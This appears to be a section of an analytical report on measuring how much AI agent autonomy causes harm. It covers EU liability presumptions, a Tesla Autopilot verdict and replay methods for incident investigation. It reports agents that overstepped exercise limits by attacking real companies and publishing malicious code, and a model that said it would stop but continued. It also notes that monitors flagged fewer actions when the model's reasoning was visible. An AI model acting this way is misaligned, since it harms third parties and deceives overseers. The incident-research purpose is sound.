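The European Union has made it easier for injured people to prove causation. Its new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The person claiming compensation normally has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage. Article 10 tells courts to presume the causal link in two situations:

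- The claimant has shown that the product is defective and that the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect.
- The claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and has shown that it is likely.

In the second situation, courts can also presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

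Suppose an update stops a personal assistant from asking for confirmation before it deletes files, and the assistant then erases a family's photographs. The directive covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. If a court decided that the missing confirmation step was a defect, it could presume that the defect caused the loss, since unwanted deletions are to be expected without that step. The manufacturer could try to show that the owner would have clicked "yes" anyway.

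A presumption decides which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but it doesn't make causation more likely. If researchers counted every successful claim of this kind as harm caused by autonomy, they would include some losses that a confirmation step would not have prevented. The directive also wouldn't help the 500 customers whose addresses leaked, because it doesn't count a breach of privacy alone as damage.

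### The Tesla jury's percentages

Courts sometimes assign percentages that look like measurements of causation. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and looked for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

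In August 2025, in Benavides v. Tesla, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The jury awarded about $129 million in compensatory damages, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

The jury's percentages describe fault. On the plaintiffs' account, the crash would not have happened if either McGee had watched the road or Tesla had designed Autopilot with better safeguards. Both failures would then be but-for causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1. The jury could still assign more of the fault to McGee because it was judging how badly each side had behaved.

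The 33% is therefore not the share of such crashes that better safeguards would prevent. Suppose ten crashes happened in exactly this way, and the jury in each case assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla. If the plaintiffs were right about the safeguards, adding them would have prevented all ten crashes, as would attentive driving.

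## Replaying an incident with one condition changed

An investigator can often get an approximate answer to the but-for test by rerunning an AI agent from an earlier point in the incident with one condition changed. Audita uses this method to check its results.

### How a replay works

A replay, which researchers also call resampling, has four steps:

1. Choose a point in the incident and restore what the agent had in its context window there, including its instructions, notes and tool results.
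2. Change one condition.
3. Run the agent from that point many times, both with and without the change.
4. Compare how often the two sets of runs end in harm.

Suppose an investigator restores Summer Yue's email agent to the moment after compaction dropped her instruction not to act. In this invented example, the agent deletes her mail in 96 of 100 runs with nothing changed. When the investigator makes the mail software require confirmation for each deletion, Yue loses mail in 12 of 100 runs, because people sometimes confirm without reading.

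The result is a change in probability because a language model's output is partly random, so the same agent in the same state can act differently each time. Even without the confirmation step, the mail survived in 4 of the 100 runs. By the formula given earlier for the probability of necessity, the chance that a confirmation step would have saved Yue's mail is between 88% and 92%. This range is specific to her inbox, unlike an average from a trial.

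A single replay shows very little. If the unchanged agent does harm in 45% of runs, a single changed run has a 55% chance of ending harmlessly even if the change has no effect.

The point where the replay starts also matters. Suppose compaction drops the ban in only a quarter of runs, and the agent never deletes anything while the ban is still in its context.

| Replay starts | Mail lost without confirmation | Mail lost with confirmation | Difference |
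|---|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | 24 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 21 points |
| After compaction has dropped the ban | 96 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 84 points |

Confirmation prevents seven-eighths of the losses in both rows, but the difference in percentage points is four times as large in the second. Only replays from the earlier starting point can show that compaction contributed, because by the later one the agent has already lost the ban. To explain Yue's loss, the investigator should measure the effect of confirmation from the later starting point, since her agent had lost the ban. The earlier starting point is better for predicting what will happen to other users.

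### Anthropic's replays

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic replayed three of the incidents, and in the longer replays another Claude model simulated the tools' responses.

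In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. It repeatedly stated in its written reasoning that the internet was simulated. If that belief explained its conduct, better evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Anthropic added such evidence at the model's 58th and 67th actions and ran the model for five turns from each.

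In replays from action 67, the evidence raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model's behavior barely changed. Whether the evidence pointed to a real or a simulated internet, or Anthropic added none, the model acted outside the exercise in 74% to 89% of runs from action 58 and about 45% from action 67. It mostly stopped only when Anthropic added a line stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica. With that line added, it never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

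Claude Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of evidence. It found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it.

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Did something more intrusive | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
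| A banner saying that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 runs in each row. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the banner's effect is about 28 to 64 points, so the effect is large but its size is uncertain. The missing sign about authorization affected Opus 4.7's conduct much more than any doubt about whether the company was real.

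Mythos 5 also responded to instructions, but the effect weakened within a few turns. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in 40% when three of its own turns followed it. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An investigator who tested only one position could report 90% or 40% as the effect of the same reminder.

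Anthropic suspects that a model tends to continue what it has just been doing. Anthropic acknowledges that, if so, a replay that starts late in an incident will partly measure the effect of the agent's earlier misbehavior, which is still in its context.

The third incident shows why a replay also needs a neutral change for comparison. An internal research model broke into a third party's system, then stopped when it recognized a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of runs, so it may have stopped by chance in the original incident. Anthropic then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning. The model stopped in 100% of runs when the sentence said the situation was real, 0% when it said the internet was simulated, and 14% when it was neutral. The interruption itself may therefore cause part of any inserted sentence's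 effect, which makes 14% a fairer baseline than 5.5%.

A low chance of stopping at any one point can add up over a long run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time. If instead the same tendency determined every decision, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

Asking the model what it would have done is a poor substitute for a replay. In 225 of 300 answers, the internal model said it would not proceed against a target it knew was real. In 210 of those 225, it continued the task anyway, usually after arguing that its targets were simulated.

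### Internet access in the Anthropic and AISI incidents

Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. That makes internet access a but-for cause, and establishing this doesn't require a replay, because an agent with no connection can't reach an outside company. There may still have been other causes, since the operator's note would probably have protected the company from Opus 4.7 even with the connection open.

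The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, but it had deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

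Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The share of runs is more informative than the number of actions, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. But even the runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online.

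Cutting off the internet would also have prevented this incident, but it would have removed something the exercise was meant to include. AISI is now building finer network controls. A replay could test them, for example by letting the agent download approved tools but not post anything.

AISI lists other contributing causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the open internet. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

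### AISI's replays

AISI (2026) published its own replays in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), describes the method. The researchers generated the compaction summary that Mythos 5 would have had just before it submitted the malicious code. They then edited the summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

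The researchers added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the people involved were outside the exercise's authorized targets, and ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs (95% confidence interval about 86% to 100%), even though it mostly answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs (about 3% to 31%).

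This is strong evidence that the added section changed Mythos 5's conduct, but it doesn't show which part did so. The section contained a ban on attacking, a reminder that the people were real and out of scope, and an instruction for the model to undo its earlier actions against them.

Järviniemi and colleagues also replaced misleading words in the starting summary, which in the incident had called the real people "personas". They did this in every version, including the one with no clarifications. Mythos 5 kept attacking, so by this point the attack didn't depend on those words. The words could still have mattered earlier, when the model was choosing its plan.

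The step at which the replay began had a large effect here as well. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its original runs, but it continued the attack in every replay that began just before it submitted the code, unless the replay included the order not to attack. The two rates also measure different things, because the replays counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Neither rate measures how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use.

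### Replaying with a different model

An investigator can also keep the situation the same and change the model. Anthropic gave newer models the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Mythos 5 itself held back in about 23% of runs, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. This test covers only one turn, and the newer models continued a transcript written by another model.

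Anthropic and AISI therefore also built simulated exercises in which each model acted for itself over many turns.

| Model | Anthropic: took a severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did worst in both exercises. The newer models' rates differ widely between the columns, partly because Anthropic counted a broader set of actions, including faking an identity. Its simulation also used an AI auditor that tried to provoke bad behavior. The absolute rates depend too much on these choices to serve as forecasts.

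The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. In Anthropic's exercise, the newer models did severe harm only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. In AISI's exercise, the newer models suspected far more often than Mythos 5 did that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test.

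Swapping the model doesn't isolate capability either, because the models also differ in training. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 and did less harm, so a lack of skill can't explain the fall from 82% to 33%. Capability may still have limited Mythos 5, since the main reason it gave in AISI's exercise for not completing an attack was a practical barrier. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5 would probably have completed more attacks if it had the same tendencies but more skill or wider access.

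### What the replays leave unknown about autonomy

Neither Anthropic's September assessment nor the investigation by Järviniemi and colleagues includes a replay in which a person had to approve the agent's actions, so every rate above comes from an agent working alone. The replays show what else the harm depended on without supervision, but not how much of it supervision would have prevented.

Anthropic came closest by changing the internal research model's instructions to say that it could end the task, without penalty, if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. Replayed from the point where its original target went down, the model gave up within four turns in every run. Replayed from a later point, where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of runs. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic did not replay, an early version of Claude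 Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times but couldn't because of a misconfiguration. A working way to hand the task back might therefore have prevented some of the harm. But the agent decides when to use it, so the result doesn't show what a reviewer would have caught.

Anthropic also found that Claude Code's auto-mode classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal model's. After repeated blocks, the software would have passed the decision to a person, and nobody has tested what people would have decided in these incidents.

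Autonomy's share of the harm could be anywhere from 14% to 76%, assuming that reviewers in these incidents would have done as well as people did in the approval experiments described earlier, and that the agents would not have found a way around refusals.

Reviewers would probably have struggled, for two reasons. Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions in its incident. A person who spent 33 seconds on each, the median time with the best approval display tested earlier, would need about 17 hours to review them all. Mythos 5's explanations might also have misled the reviewer. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't.

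In the AISI incident, a human maintainer of the open-source project stopped the worst attempt by refusing the malicious code. This shows that review can work, but the maintainer was the target of the attack, not the agent's user. Under this report's definitions, the refusal was a safeguard in the deployment context and did not change the agent's autonomy.

A replay with human approval would be fairly easy to add, because the tools are already simulated. Starting from Mythos 5's action 67, the software could hold every action outside the exercise until a reviewer approved or rejected it. Some reviewers should see the model's reasoning and others only the action, to test whether the reasoning misleads people.

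### The information a replay needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), offers a framework for deciding what to change in a replay. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- **System factors** are features of the agent that stay the same across uses, such as its training, standing instructions and scaffolding.
- **Contextual factors** include the task, the tools and the information the agent receives.
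- **Cognitive errors** are failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly.

One incident can involve a contextual factor, a system factor and a cognitive error. If hidden text on a web page leads an agent to send private data to a stranger, the text is the contextual factor, the failure to filter it is the system factor, and the agent's mistake about whose instructions to follow is the cognitive error.

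Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep three kinds of information for investigators, and a replay needs all of them.

| Information | Use in a replay |
|---|---|
| Activity logs | Restore the instructions, reasoning and tool results at the chosen step |
| System documentation and access | Run the same model version with the same harness and settings |
| Information about tools | Simulate what each tool would have returned after a new action |

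The logs should record what the agent saw as well as what happened. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its scaffolding doesn't show it all the error messages. A replay that showed the agent every error message would make it look more competent than it was during the incident.

Public incident databases rarely contain enough information to replay an incident. Reporting is voluntary, and companies usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's reasoning. A company that uses another firm's model may need that firm's help to run a replay, because it can't restore an old version of the model by itself.

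The framework has no separate category for autonomy. An approval step would come under scaffolding, and wide permissions under tools. An investigator who wants to replay an incident with supervision should also record which actions needed approval, who was available to review them, and what that person would have seen.

### Dividing the effect of one decision

Changing one decision can also change what people and agents do next. If a reviewer refuses a deletion, the mail is kept for the moment, but the agent may become more cautious and the reviewer more alert. A replay measures the combined effect of the refusal and these changes in behavior.

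*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for separating these parts. Its example is a simulated hospital patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step, an AI recommends a treatment and a simulated clinician accepts or overrides it. In one case where treatment failed, the clinician had accepted the AI's recommendation to use mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had instead given drugs to raise blood pressure, treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success.

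The researchers first imagine that the patient still gets the original treatment at step 10, but the AI and clinician later act as they would have after the override. The estimated chance of success is then 37.4%, which is the part of the effect that comes from their later decisions. The remaining 44.6 points come from the override's influence on the patient's condition. This split resembles the earlier division of a model upgrade's effect into direct and indirect parts.

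The method then uses the Shapley value to divide the 37.4 points between the AI and the clinician. The approximate shares of the whole effect are as follows.

| How the override would have helped | Share of the effect |
|---|---|
| Through the patient's condition | 54.4% |
| Through the AI's later recommendations | 26.5% |
| Through the clinician's later decisions | 19.1% |

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using these shares to assign blame. A clinician might reasonably have foreseen the effect on the patient but not how an unfamiliar AI would respond. On that view, the clinician deserves 73.5% of the blame for the decision, excluding the AI's 26.5%.

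They also varied how often the clinician accepted the AI's recommendations. As acceptance rose, less of the effect passed through the clinician's later decisions and more through the AI's. When the clinician accepted everything, the clinician's share fell to zero. A reviewer who approves every request would also have a share of zero, since changing an earlier decision can't change what she does next.

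These percentages divide the effect of one decision, so they don't measure how much harm the AI's autonomy caused. To estimate that, the researchers would have to compare how often patients die with and without a clinician who can override the AI.

The method is also harder to apply to a real incident than an ordinary replay. A replay draws new random choices each time. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead infer which random factors could have produced the original events, then keep those factors the same while changing the decision. This better addresses what would have happened to that particular patient, but it requires a causal model of the whole situation and assumptions about how chance works in it. Two models can fit the recorded data equally well and still imply different outcomes for the changed decision. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in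 practice, and suggest reporting a range instead of a single figure.
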